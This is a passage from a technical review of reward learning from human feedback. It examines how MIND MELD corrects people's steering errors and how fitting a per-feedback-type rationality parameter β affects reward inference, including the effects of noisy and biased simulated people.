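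The network can shrink, enlarge or shift a turn on any course, but its input doesn't include the road, so it can't determine whether a hard turn was necessary. Its corrections therefore depend on how sharp the turns in the calibration runs were. Suppose, for example, that the ideal angles in those runs follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, and that a participant adds random errors with the same standard deviation. The best estimate of the ideal angle is then half the participant's angle. On a course with sharper bends, where the ideal angles have a standard deviation of 120 degrees, the best estimate is four-fifths of the participant's angle. A frozen network would still halve the angle, reducing a 200-degree turn to 100 degrees when 160 would be better. Schwarzer and colleagues' network, which infers rewards directly from behavior, has the same weakness.

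### Teaching the car

The 42 new participants taught the car by all three methods, in random order. According to Hedlund-Botti's project page for *MIND MELD*, each method had twelve trials, and the new course had more obstacles and turns than the calibration runs. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with behavioral cloning. Every participant's car had reached the ball at least once by the seventh trial with MIND MELD. With each of the other methods, at least one participant's car never reached it in twelve trials.

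The table shows the car's average distance from the ball at the end of a run. It includes a later test in which Schrum corrected each participant's labels using the vector of another participant, chosen at random, and then retrained the car.

| What the car learned from | Mean final distance |
|---|---|
| Labels corrected with the person's own vector | 20.4 |
| Labels corrected with someone else's vector | 22.2 |
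| Uncorrected labels (DAgger) | 24.8 |
| The person's own driving (behavioral cloning) | 28.2 |

Someone else's vector gave about 60% of the improvement over DAgger that the participant's own vector gave, so much of the benefit came from correcting errors that people have in common. An average vector would probably do better than one randomly chosen person's, so fitting a vector to each person may add even less than the table suggests. It still helps, though, and the car did worse the more the borrowed vector differed from the participant's own.

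Schrum and colleagues also checked whether the vectors describe recognizable habits. They matched each participant's wheel movements to the ideal ones, allowing for differences in timing, and measured how much the participant over-corrected and how late their movements were. The vectors correlated with over-correction (r = −0.47) and with timing (r = 0.49). These correlations are moderate, each explaining less than a quarter of the variation. In a pilot with 34 people, Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay found stronger correlations of −0.69 and 0.70 (*Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, 2021).

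The correction brought labels 55% closer to the ideal for the 76 people whose data trained the network, but only 37.6% closer for the 42 new people. Some drop is normal, since the researchers had fitted the whole network to the first group and only a vector to each person in the second. But both figures come from the calibration runs, so they don't show how much the labels improved on the new course. The only evidence for that is indirect, from the car's better driving.

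The new course also resembled the calibration runs, and Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that it came from the same distribution. According to the thesis, the pilot's twelve runs had few obstacles, and the car never reached the ball. The researchers decided that these runs didn't represent the task well enough, so they added successful runs and more obstacles to make calibration more like the test. This is sensible for training a car, but it makes the study a fairly easy test of whether people's habits carry over from one task to another.

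### Errors by whose standard?

The participants knew that the car should reach the ball and avoid obstacles, but Schrum notes that nobody explicitly told them to take the shortest path. The ideal labels are based on the assumption that they wanted to. A cautious participant who steers well clear of obstacles will turn the wheel further than the planner would, and the network will treat some of this caution as over-correction and remove it.

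Schrum and colleagues recognized the problem in their pilot, noting that one person may prefer a scenic route and another the fastest. The thesis leaves separating preferences from errors to future work and proposes that the robot ask people what they intend. A simpler remedy during calibration would be to tell participants to take the shortest safe route, or to pay them more for shorter safe routes. Their standard for a good route would then be much closer to the planner's.

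We can't tell from the results how much this matters. Cars trained with MIND MELD took shorter routes than cars trained with DAgger, and Schrum suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that this is what participants wanted. But a network trained to move labels toward the planner's short routes would probably shorten routes whatever people wanted. Another test is somewhat reassuring. Schrum shifted the ideal labels away from the planner's answers before training, and MIND MELD still beat DAgger when the shift reached 15%, although its advantage shrank as the shift grew, so the planner's answers don't have to be exact. But this test shifted the ideal for everyone, whereas differences in taste would make it wrong for only some people.

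### From steering to rewards

A system that infers rewards could use corrected labels instead of raw ones. Suppose a car travels at 10 meters per second and the person reacts 0.86 seconds late. Their turn begins 8.6 meters too late, perhaps after the car has passed an obstacle. With the raw label, a system that uses the Boltzmann model must either infer that the person dislikes the empty road beyond the obstacle or treat the late turn as noise and lower β. Moving the start of the turn back 8.6 meters would avoid both mistakes.

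The observer would still need a β, because a 37.6% improvement leaves more than 60% of the error. The observer should estimate β from the corrected labels on the calibration runs, because a β estimated from the raw labels would be too low for the corrected ones and would make the inferred differences in reward too large.

Separating a shared network from a personal vector could also reduce the data each person must provide to calibrate a whole planner. Shah and colleagues' planner needed far more examples than one person could provide. A planner trained on many people, with a personal vector as an extra input, might need only a few calibration tasks from each new user. It would work less well for anyone whose errors were unlike those of the people it was trained on. MIND MELD has been tried on few such people, since most of its participants were students and their average age was about 22.6.

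The study did not test whether a vector stays accurate when the person's goal changes. The goal on the new course was the same as in calibration, so the researchers knew it throughout. A person who turns the wheel too far when steering toward a ball may steer more gently when the goal is a comfortable ride. To test this, researchers could calibrate people on one assigned goal and then measure their errors under another.

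### Telling people about their errors

MIND MELD corrects people's labels without notifying them, so they may keep making the same errors with every robot they teach. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023) instead used the personal vectors to advise people.

This required estimating a person's errors from their vector. The researchers added a part to the network that predicts from each vector how much the person over-corrects and how late they are. They also found the vector for which the network makes the smallest corrections, which represents a perfect teacher, and drew two lines through it. One line separates people who turn too far from those who turn too little, and the other separates late people from early ones. A person's distance from each line measures the size of that error. The program sorts the distances into four bands, and its advice ranges from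 praise to telling the person to turn the wheel "a lot" more or less.

Schrum describes three studies of this advice. In the first, 27 people completed the calibration runs four times. Between rounds, one group received advice about over- and under-correcting, and its average distance from the perfect teacher on that measure fell by 0.33. A second group received deliberately bad advice: the worst teachers were told they were doing well, and the best were told they were making large errors. That group's average distance rose by 0.30. A third group received no advice, and its average distance changed by only 0.01, so repeating the runs did not by itself change people's habits.

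Each group had only about nine people, but good and bad advice had nearly equal and opposite effects. Over-correcting evidently depends partly on what people think the robot needs from them, rather than being a fixed trait as reaction speed might be. Even a change in the instructions between calibration and the target task could therefore make a frozen estimate wrong.

Changing how much people turned the wheel also affected their timing. People who got better at turning the right amount tended to get worse at timing, while those who received bad advice about the amount got better at timing. If a system gave advice about over-correction and then updated only its estimate of over-correction, its timing estimate would therefore be wrong. In the second study, with 39 people, advice about both errors improved labels overall compared with no advice, but advice about only the larger error had no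 clear effect.

The third study tested whether the advice helps on new courses. Sixty people completed the calibration runs, taught the car three new courses, and then completed the calibration runs again. On the third course, cars whose teachers had received advice finished significantly closer to the goal (p = 0.045). Those teachers also improved more at turning the wheel the right amount, though the improvement in timing was not statistically significant.

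### What advice does to a frozen estimate

Suppose someone turns the wheel 34 degrees too far, and the frozen correction removes all 34. The person then receives advice and learns to turn only 10 degrees too far. If the system still subtracts 34, the corrected label is 24 degrees short, which is worse than no correction. In general, a frozen correction that used to be exact makes labels less accurate once the person has fixed more than half of the original error.

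A frozen β has the same problem. If advice makes a person more reliable after calibration, a system that still uses the old value will overestimate differences in reward.

A calibration task can also give people feedback. If a points game shows the score after every choice, people can see their errors, so their rationality parameter β may rise while the experimenter is measuring it. If the target task provides no score, hiding the score during calibration would probably give a more relevant estimate. If the experimenter wants people to improve, it would be better to give all the advice before measuring the remaining errors.

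Repeating the calibration runs after every piece of advice would be tedious, so Schrum and colleagues built a second network to estimate a person's new vector as that person teaches. It takes the person's latest demonstrations, their earlier vectors and the advice they have received. It needs no ideal labels on the new course, though the researchers trained it on data from their first two studies, which had those labels.

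This network has to infer how much someone is erring on a course where it doesn't know the right behavior, which is the problem calibration was supposed to avoid. It can do so only if errors look much the same on every course. A large, fast turn of the wheel may be over-correction or the right response to a sharp bend. The estimates were of some use, since people whose estimated vectors were further from the perfect teacher's had cars that finished further from the goal, but the correlation was only 0.23. An occasional calibration run would check the estimates and take much less time than repeating all sixteen.

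Later work has also moved toward robots that explain themselves. In Botti (2024), *Improving Learning from Demonstration in Real-World Scenarios*, the robot responds to a person's intervention by explaining, in terms they can understand, what it infers went wrong. If such explanations change how people intervene, the system will also have to update its estimates of people's errors.

### When a late correction is informative

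How people correct a robot may also depend on how competent it seems. Schrum and colleagues assume that a person's style stays constant during the study, though they expect it to change over longer periods. But the car improves as the person teaches it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report that in their earlier work people corrected a robot sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when it seemed more competent. A delay measured while people watch a mix of good and bad runs might therefore be too long once the car drives well.

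Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald treat the timing of a correction as evidence about what the person wants. They study people who physically take hold of a robot arm and redirect it. First, they train a network on trials with known goals to predict when someone will intervene, given the arm's planned motion ξ and the goal g. Then they use it to infer an unknown goal from the time t at which a person intervenes. If all the candidate goals are equally likely beforehand,

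P(g | t, ξ) ∝ P(t | g, ξ).

Suppose a robot arm starts toward two cups and then veers left. Someone who wants the left cup has little reason to intervene, while someone who wants the right cup will probably do so soon after the arm veers. An intervention at that moment is evidence for the right cup, even before the person has pushed the arm far. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald found that the intervention's timing helped identify the goal early in a correction, but did little to locate it more precisely once the correction was complete.

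This is closer to reward inference than MIND MELD is, because the output is a goal instead of a better label. It also shows a risk of correcting every delay. Part of a delay is reaction time, which is unrelated to the person's aims, but during another part the person may still have been content with what the robot was doing. Trials with known goals can help separate the two, because the experimenter knows when the robot first departed from the goal. A person who takes about a second to respond to every obvious mistake is probably slow to react, whereas one who responds at once to a wrong turn but lets a wide turn continue probably doesn't mind wide turns.

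## Fitting one noise parameter for each type of feedback

A person who steers a car badly may still be good at judging which of two drives went better. MIND MELD measures only how people err when steering. Ghosal and colleagues measure β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and e-stops on tasks with assigned rewards, then hold those values fixed while inferring a reward function. Their paper, the most direct test of this two-stage design, compares fitted values of β with the usual default of 1, first in simulation and then with seven people.

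### What β means for each type

Ghosal and colleagues use the Boltzmann choice model for all three types of feedback, and only the options differ. In a comparison, the options are two routes, and r is the total reward along each route.

For an e-stop, the robot shows the person a planned route of T steps, and the person picks the step t after which it should halt:

P(t | r, β) = exp(β × r(first t steps)) / Σ exp(β × r(first k steps)),

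where the sum runs over every stopping point k from 0 to T. Suppose the robot's running total would start at 0 and then be 1, 2, 1 and 0 after each of four steps. A person with β = 1 stops the robot at the peak 50% of the time, and a person with β = 3 does so 91% of the time.

In a demonstration, the person chooses a move at every step, so the probability is a product:

P(demonstration | r, β) = Π [exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, b))].

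The product is over each situation s and the move a that the person made there, and the sum is over every possible move b. Q(s, a) is the value of the move, including later rewards. Ghosal and colleagues calculate it assuming that the person will keep choosing noisily, and they include a bonus for randomness in later choices, as is common in such models.

Each type of feedback gets its own β mainly because some types are harder to give than others. An awkward joystick makes demonstrations noisier but has no effect on comparisons. The same β also gives different error rates in different formulas. At β = 1, a person comparing two 25-step routes that differ by 0.2 points a step, or five points in total, picks the better one 99% of the time. With two moves whose values differ by 0.2 points, the person picks the better one only 55% of the time. Modeling someone who takes equal care over both tasks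 might therefore still require two values of β.

Ghosal and colleagues fit β separately for each type of feedback. The estimate, β̂, is the value that makes all the calibration feedback of that type most probable. For demonstrations, they have to recalculate Q for every candidate β, but they are still searching for a single number.

### Simulated people on colored grids

The simulations use 10×10 grids of tiles in four colors, with a goal in the bottom-right corner. A reward function sets the points for landing on each color. About one move in ten goes wrong by chance. Each simulated person gives five pieces of feedback under each of four calibration reward functions, then five more under a new reward function that the robot has to infer.

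Ghosal and colleagues treat the four rewards as a vector of length 1 and approximate the possible vectors with 1,000 candidates. Fixing the length gives every candidate the same overall strength, which removes much of the confusion between careless people with strong preferences and careful people with weak ones. Ghosal and colleagues could therefore have estimated β and the reward together from the target feedback. They mention this alternative but don't test it, so their results show that fitting β beats using a default, but not whether a separate calibration phase beats joint estimation.

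The robot plans for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. Ghosal and colleagues score the plan by its normalized regret,

1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random).

R_inferred is the true reward that the robot's plan earns, R_true is the most the robot could have earned, and R_random is what random moves earn. A regret of 0 means the plan is perfect, and a regret of 1 means it is no better than moving at random.

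When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to significantly lower regret than the default of 1. The fitted β did about as well as the true β for all three types of feedback. When people were more reliable than the default implies, using the default did little harm.

The average error in the fitted β was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for e-stops. But 20 comparisons cannot determine β that closely for everyone. Even with the most informative differences in reward, the standard error would be about a third of β, or 0.34 for a person with β = 1. The reported averages probably come from very noisy simulated people, for whom a third of β is small, or from a test with more feedback. It is easier to estimate β closely from demonstrations because each one contains many choices.

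### Why it is safer to assume too much noise

Suppose a person picks the better of two routes 80% of the time when it is better by three points, so β is 0.46. The robot sees five comparisons and considers two reward functions. Under the true one, the routes in each comparison differ by three points, and the person picked the better route four times and the worse route once. Under the false one, the routes differ by only a tenth of a point, and the person picked the better route every time. If both reward functions were equally plausible beforehand, the odds depend on the assumed β as follows.

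| Assumed β | Odds after five comparisons |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 to 1 for the true reward function |
| 0.46 (correct) | 2.3 to 1 for the true reward function |
| 1 | about even |
| 5 | 300,000 to 1 for the false reward function |

At a low β, every answer shifts the odds a little, so four good answers outweigh one slip. At a high β, the slip is almost impossible under the true reward function, and each good answer offsets only a little of it, because good answers are fairly likely under the false one too. At β = 5, offsetting one slip would take about 31 good answers. A robot that assumes too little noise can therefore become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that assumes too much stays unsure and needs more feedback.

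Ghosal and colleagues support the asymmetry with three propositions. The most useful is that if the person picks an option worth d points less than the best one, the probability of that pick under the true reward function is at most exp(−β̂ × d). For a two-point mistake, the limit is 14% at β̂ = 1 and 0.005% at β̂ = 5.

According to another proposition, the robot becomes more confident as β̂ increases. At β̂ = 0, feedback doesn't change the robot's beliefs at all. As β̂ grows without limit, all the probability goes to reward functions under which the person's choice was the best available. The proof covers these two extremes, but confidence doesn't always rise steadily between them. Suppose the robot thinks A is equally likely to be better than B by one point or by ten, and the person picks A. At β̂ = 0.5, the odds favor ten points by 1.6 to 1. At a very large β̂ they are even again, because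 the person would almost certainly pick A under either reward function.

The remaining proposition is that if the person never errs, the true reward function is always among those that make the feedback most probable, whatever β̂ is. If this were true, a low β̂ would do almost no harm. But it is false in general, and the proof leaves out the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which differs between reward functions. If A is really better by one point, a person who never errs picks A, but the reward function that makes A better by ten points makes that pick more probable at any ordinary β̂. The proposition is still false if the length of the reward vector is fixed. For example, if A crosses one more red tile than B, and the true rewards are 0.6 for red and 0.8 for blue, a reward function with 1 for red and 0 for blue makes the pick of A more probable than the true one does.

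In these two-option examples, the mistaken reward function still ranks A above B, so a low β̂ changes the size of the inferred preference but not its direction. The simulations are better evidence for the asymmetry than this proposition, and they measure regret, which depends mostly on direction.

The asymmetry weakens when Ghosal and colleagues measure the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors instead of regret. On this measure, the default does worse than the fitted β when it underestimates people's reliability, even though its regret is about the same. They explain the difference by noting that adding a constant to a reward function can leave behavior unchanged. Another likely cause is that an unsure robot averages many candidate reward vectors that point in different directions, which produces a shorter vector. If the true rewards are 1 for red and 0 for the other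 colors, and the robot infers 0.3 for red and 0 for the others, the squared error is 0.49, but the ranking of the colors is correct. The error would matter if the robot had to weigh red tiles against something outside the grid, such as battery use.

Other simulations also favor a low guess. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tested every pairing of four true and four assumed values of β 30 times and concluded that slight underestimation is safer than overestimation. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combined demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, and made the simulated people noisier than the model assumed. The table shows the resulting plans' scores on two grids before and after the noise was added. A score of 100 is close to optimal, and 0 is random.

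| Feedback the model learned from | Feedback with added noise | First grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 80 → 20 |
| Demonstrations only | Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 95 → 10 |
| All four types | Comparisons | 100 → 90 | 100 → 90 |
| All four types | Demonstrations | 100 → 38 | 100 → 50 |

The other types of feedback made up for noisy comparisons but not for noisy demonstrations, even though each grid had only one demonstration, along with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings and 256 stops. The figures are averages of ten runs, with standard errors of roughly 10 to 15 points, and the noise added to the two types of feedback may not be equivalent. Still, the results suggest that someone with time to calibrate only one type of feedback should start with demonstrations.

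An experimenter who has to fix β using an uncertain estimate β̂ could reasonably choose a value a little below β̂. Ghosal and colleagues give similar advice for cases where no accurate estimate is available. Whether this is good advice depends on what the robot will do with the rewards. When nothing fixes the length of the reward vector and there is plenty of feedback, a β that is too low makes every inferred difference in reward too large, so the robot will give up too much to satisfy the person's preferences.

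### Deciding which question to ask

A robot that can choose between types of feedback also needs β to decide what to ask for. In Ghosal and colleagues' method, the robot chooses the request with the highest expected information gain, the measure that Dubey and colleagues used to choose planning tasks. Calculating this gain requires predicting the answers to each possible request, and those predictions depend on β. A wrong β can therefore lead the robot to ask a less informative question as well as to misread the answer.

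Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when the person is reliable. A reliable person's demonstration is more informative because they choose from every possible route instead of just two. When the person is noisy, comparisons are more informative, even if β is the same for both types of feedback.

They explain the reversal with a small artificial problem, adapted here with invented numbers. A person cares about only one color, either red or blue, and either likes or dislikes it. The robot considers all four possibilities equally likely, so it has two bits of uncertainty, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Each color has ten routes. One has far more of the color than usual and one has far less, and these are worth 2 points if they suit the person and −2 if they don't. The other eight have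 slightly more or slightly less, and are worth half a point or minus half a point. Routes that vary only the color the person doesn't care about are worth nothing.

In a demonstration, the person picks any of the 20 routes. In a comparison, the robot offers the two extreme routes for one color. The expected information gains are as follows.

| Person's β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
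| 0.5 | 0.09 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 3 | 1.87 bits | 0.50 bits |

At β = 0.5, the person's demonstration will probably be one of the 16 mild routes, which reveals very little. The comparison leaves those routes out, so the person has to choose between two that are far apart. At β = 3, the person usually demonstrates the best route, which reveals both the color and whether they like it. The comparison then reveals less, because half the time it is about a color the person doesn't care about.

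This reversal means that the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons may begin with the less informative type of feedback. It also makes a single default β risky, because a robot that assumes β = 1 for someone whose demonstrations are almost random will keep asking for demonstrations.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the two uses of β separately by giving the robot the correct value for choosing requests, for interpreting answers, for both or for neither. In the main test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for e-stops, and the default was 1. Using the correct β to choose requests mattered a great deal because it led the robot to ask for comparisons. If the robot then interpreted the answers with the default β, it underestimated their reliability, but this did less harm.

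In a second test, the true values of β were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for e-stops, and the default was 10. The robot still mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable type, so a wrong β did less damage to its choice of requests. But it gave the answers far too much weight, and the correct β now mattered more for interpreting them. In a third test, the default was again too high, but comparisons were the most reliable type, and the robot needed the correct β both to choose requests and to interpret the answers.

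Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that these calculations measure information per request and don't account for how long each request takes. A person who needs a minute to compare two complicated routes could perhaps have given several demonstrations in that time.

### Seven people and five assigned rewards

The user study used the same kind of grid. Its seven participants were between 21 and 58 years old, with a mean age of 28. Each received five reward functions in turn, displayed as a list of points for each color, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each function, but no e-stops. Participants earned 250 points for reaching the goal within 25 steps, which made the goal worth reaching, though not always by the shortest path.

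Ghosal and colleagues made demonstrations hard on purpose. Participants steered a circle with the arrow keys while the program ran at six steps a second, and if they pressed nothing, the circle kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time to study a trace of each route and a count of its steps on each color.

To test the fitted β, Ghosal and colleagues set aside one reward function at a time. Using the feedback on the other four, they fitted one β for each participant's demonstrations and another for their comparisons. They then froze these values and inferred the fifth reward function from the feedback on it. This gave five results for each participant and 35 in total. They also tested a robot that chose between the two types of feedback.

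| Feedback | Fitted β compared with β = 1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Lower regret | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | No significant difference | 0.34 |
| Chosen by the robot | Much lower regret | 0.0001 |

Participants made few errors in comparisons, so the default β underestimated their reliability. The simulations had suggested that underestimating reliability does little harm. The large gain when the robot chose its own feedback fits the main simulation, in which comparisons were also far more reliable than demonstrations. This gain could come largely from learning that people compare routes better than they steer a sliding circle, which a designer could have guessed from the interface. The study does not include a robot that assumes a low β for demonstrations and a high one for comparisons.

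It also does not test whether each person needs their own values. In the MIND MELD study, correcting someone's steering with another person's vector gave about 60% of the benefit of using that person's own vector. Averaging the β for each type of feedback over other participants might also have given much of the gain here, without requiring new users to calibrate. A lower default might have helped too. In one of Ghosal and colleagues' simulations of a biased person, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought it closer to the fitted β.

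The error bars treat the 35 results as separate trials, but the results come from only seven people, and any two results for the same person share three of their four calibration reward functions. If the significance tests also treated the results as independent, the p-values are too low. Every participant also gave all 25 demonstrations before making any comparisons, so practice with the grid may have made the comparisons look easier than they would have been at the start.

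The biggest limitation is that the researchers assigned every reward function, including the one the robot had to infer. They needed to know that function to calculate regret, but participants following a fifth list of points were only repeating the calibration task with new numbers. Participants also saw their running score during demonstrations, on both the calibration and test reward functions. On a real target task, no program could show the score, because nobody has written down the reward function. People would have to work out how much they like each color, and they might do that more or less reliably than they follow a list.

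The grid and the interface also stayed the same, so the study shows that a β measured under some assigned reward functions is useful under another one on the same task. This is the easiest kind of transfer, though a method that failed at it would probably fail elsewhere too.

Ghosal and colleagues describe the calibration phase as a tool for studying how much β matters, and they leave open how to obtain β in practice. They cite MIND MELD as evidence that assigning a goal can work in a driving simulator, but expect it to be difficult in other settings. For example, a researcher who asked a nurse to adopt invented priorities about patients for an hour could hardly expect the nurse's usual judgment not to interfere. Ghosal and colleagues suggest looking for ways to fit β that don't require an explicit calibration reward.

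### Later ways of setting β

Later researchers have been more willing to vary β than to add a calibration phase. Some still use a single value. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) covers demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and e-stops, but uses the same β in all of its formulas. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulate six types of feedback and apply one noise scheme to all six. They encourage studies with people to find the appropriate value for each type.

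Baur and colleagues go further than a separate β and use a different formula for stops. In it, the chance that the person halts the robot at each step depends on how much reward the robot's moves have lost so far, with older mistakes counting for less. One number sets how unforgiving the person is, and another how quickly they forget. Unlike Ghosal and colleagues' formula, this one doesn't require the person to have seen the whole route in advance, so it suits someone who is watching the robot move. Baur and colleagues propose inferring both numbers along with the reward, though an experimenter could instead measure them on a task with a known reward. They tested their method only on simulated feedback.

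*Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), which studies a system that can consult several teachers of differing reliability, comes closest to repeating the estimator. When one item is better than another by a known amount, the paper calculates a teacher's β by dividing the log odds that the teacher picks the better item by that amount. It tested this method on simulated teachers with β of 0.01 and 1. It also proposes treating three COVID-19 tests as teachers: a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. Published studies report how often each test detects the disease in people known to have it, and the paper converts these rates into a β for each test. If a test is right 90% of the time and a correct result is worth one point more than a wrong one, its β is ln 9, or about 2.2. The published studies serve as the calibration phase, and they avoid the problem of getting a person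 to adopt an assigned goal, because a test has no goals of its own.

Other researchers vary β within a single type of feedback. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, have a language model judge each comparison and estimate the probability D that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

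so that β falls from near 1 toward 0 as D rises past the threshold θ, and k controls how sharply it falls. Two people who answer the same question differently can therefore get a different β. In tests where simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times out of four, models trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained with a fixed β.

Annotators don't have to complete a calibration task, but the method still requires known answers. Horter and colleagues choose k and θ using questions with a correct answer, and they use 20 labeled examples of each bias to find where the judge tends to give the reverse of the right answer. In effect, they calibrate the judge instead of the person. The method may not detect that a person is tired, because a careless answer doesn't necessarily look biased.

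*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses a separate β for each feature of each comparison. A value of zero means the person ignored the feature when answering. The robot does not measure these values but sets them before it asks, based on a prediction of what the person will pay attention to. Calibration could check that prediction. If a person assigned points for both speed and smoothness chooses only by speed, the β for smoothness on that question should be near zero.

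In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) present software for collecting several types of feedback. They suggest calibrating repeatedly rather than only at the start, because β could depend on the task, the person and the robot's stage of training, as well as on the type of feedback. Their software could return to examples with a known reward at set intervals, or mix them in with ordinary ones throughout. These checks would show whether people were improving with practice or getting tired. Ghosal and colleagues' study could not show this because it combined early and late feedback in each estimate.

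They also propose writing β as a weighted sum, with one term for the type of feedback, one for the task, one for the stage of training and so on. This would let researchers reuse measurements without testing every combination, which they consider infeasible. But in a sum, changing the task shifts β by the same amount for every type of feedback. On the colored grid, slowing the circle down would probably have made demonstrations much more reliable without changing the reliability of comparisons.

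## What happens when the person is biased and not merely noisy

No value of β can describe a bias toward one kind of option. Suppose a calibration task offers a near option worth 1 point and a far option worth 3, and a short-sighted person picks the near one 70% of the time. The log odds of picking the better option are ln(0.3/0.7) ≈ −0.85, and dividing by the two-point gap gives a best-fitting β of −0.42. If the researcher rules out negative values, as Ghosal and colleagues do, the best fit is practically 0. A system that fixes β at that value treats the person's choices as random and learns nothing from the target task.

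The choices are far from random, though. Suppose this person counts the far option at 19% of its value and then chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. They pick the near option 83% of the time if the far one is worth 1 point, 70% if it is worth 3, and 42% if it is worth 6. An observer who knew about the 19% could work out the far option's value from these percentages. Keeping the negative β doesn't solve the problem either. Between two near options, the same person picks the one worth two points more 98% of the time, and a system with β = −0.42 would infer that this option is worth about nine points less than the other.

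The fitted β also depends on which tasks the experimenter chooses. The table shows the same person on four sets of tasks, all with a two-point gap.

| Calibration tasks | Better option picked | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| Far option always better | 30% | −0.42 |
| Far option better half the time | 65% | 0.31 |
| Near option always better | 99.6% | 2.81 |
| Both options near | 98% | 2.00 |

Only the last row measures the person's noise. The others mix noise and short-sightedness in different proportions.

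Without a known reward, nobody could tell this short-sighted person from a patient one for whom the far option is worth 0.58 points, because both would make exactly the same choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes the general problem, in which a biased user in one environment looks the same as an unbiased user in a rescaled one, and argues that observers have to intervene instead of just watching. Assigning the rewards is one such intervention.

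### Fitting β to three simulated biases

Ghosal and colleagues tested how well fitting β works when the person is biased, using simulated people on the colored grids from their main experiments. Each bias changes how the simulated person calculates V(s), the value of being in situation s.

- **Short-sightedness.** The person values a move at r(s, a) + γV(s′), but with a discount factor γ that is too low. At γ = 0.5, a reward four steps away counts for a sixteenth of its worth.
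- **Attention to extremes.** The person replaces that sum with max[r(s, a), (1 − α)r(s, a) + αV(s′)]. When α is near 1, they judge a route by its single best moment, and when α is near 0, they look only at the immediate reward.
- **Optimism.** The person replaces the true probability T(s′ | s, a) of each outcome with one proportional to T(s′ | s, a) × exp(τ[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]). A positive τ makes good outcomes seem likelier, and a negative τ makes bad ones seem likelier. At τ = 40, a one-in-ten slip that leads somewhere a tenth of a point better seems 86% likely.

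The simulated people then used these distorted values to make choices according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The default β of 1 therefore matched their noise exactly, so fitting β could help only if a different value compensated for the bias.

For demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for short-sighted people and for those who attend to extremes, though often not as much as a robot with the true model of the bias did. It didn't help with optimism, where regret rose as τ moved away from zero in either direction. When Ghosal and colleagues combined short-sightedness with attention to extremes (γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5), regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the true model. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the last two figures are too close to rank.

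The type of feedback mattered too. Fitting β helped substantially with short-sighted comparisons, at least when the short-sightedness was mild enough for the true model to recover the reward. With e-stops, the improvement was slight and not significant. A bias about how the world works, such as optimism, should not affect comparisons of two finished routes, because the person has nothing left to predict. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a robot designed to account for this could request the type of feedback that the bias does not affect.

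Much of the benefit probably comes from caution, since a lower default β also helped with short-sighted demonstrations, and raising it to 5 did harm. But caution doesn't correct a bias. Horter and colleagues' method has the same limit, because it gives less weight to answers that look biased instead of correcting them.

### A bias that passes two tests and still defeats the inference

Ghosal and colleagues studied when fitting works by replacing the sampled demonstrations with each biased person's exact choice probabilities, as if they had unlimited data. They first calculated how much the fitted β varies across reward functions. If it varies a lot, a value measured under the calibration rewards will be wrong under the target reward. The fitted β varied little for short-sightedness and more for optimism, probably in part because an optimist's misjudgments depend on the rewards.

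They also asked whether any Boltzmann-rational person would behave like the biased one. They measured the difference with the KL divergence, the average log-likelihood an observer loses by predicting the person's behavior with the model instead of the true probabilities. It is zero when the two match. For a given true reward function, they calculated the divergence between the biased behavior and Boltzmann behavior under every other candidate reward function. Some candidates produced behavior close to the short-sighted person's, but none came close to the behavior of extreme optimists or pessimists, with τ at 40 or −40.

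At γ = 0.1, short-sightedness scored well on both measures, since the fitted β hardly varied and the divergences were near zero. Yet the robot did worse with the fitted β than with the true model. The divergences were all about the same size, so nearly every reward function explained the behavior equally well.

A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose a person with γ = 0.1 and β = 1 chooses between paths to a red tile and a blue tile, both two steps further on, so they discount each tile's reward to a hundredth of its value. If red is worth one point more, they choose it 50.25% of the time. The fitted β stays at 0.01 whichever color is better. A Boltzmann-rational person with that β behaves identically, so the divergence is zero. But an observer would need about 60,000 choices, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which color the person prefers.

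Knowing the bias would not help in that case, but it does help on a full grid, because a very short-sighted person's moves still reveal how they feel about the next tile. An observer with the true model can attribute each move to that feeling, whereas the Boltzmann model assumes that the person also cares where the path leads.

Variance is an easy test to pass when β is small. If the fitted β ranges from 0.01 to 0.03, its variance is tiny, but a frozen value could still make the inferred differences in reward three times too large. The results for attention to extremes also suggest that the spread of the divergences is a better guide. The fitted β did about as well as the true model where some reward functions explained the behavior much better than others, and worse where they all explained it about equally well. The settings where β varied least were among those where it did worse than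 the true model.

### When a bias reveals more than rational behavior

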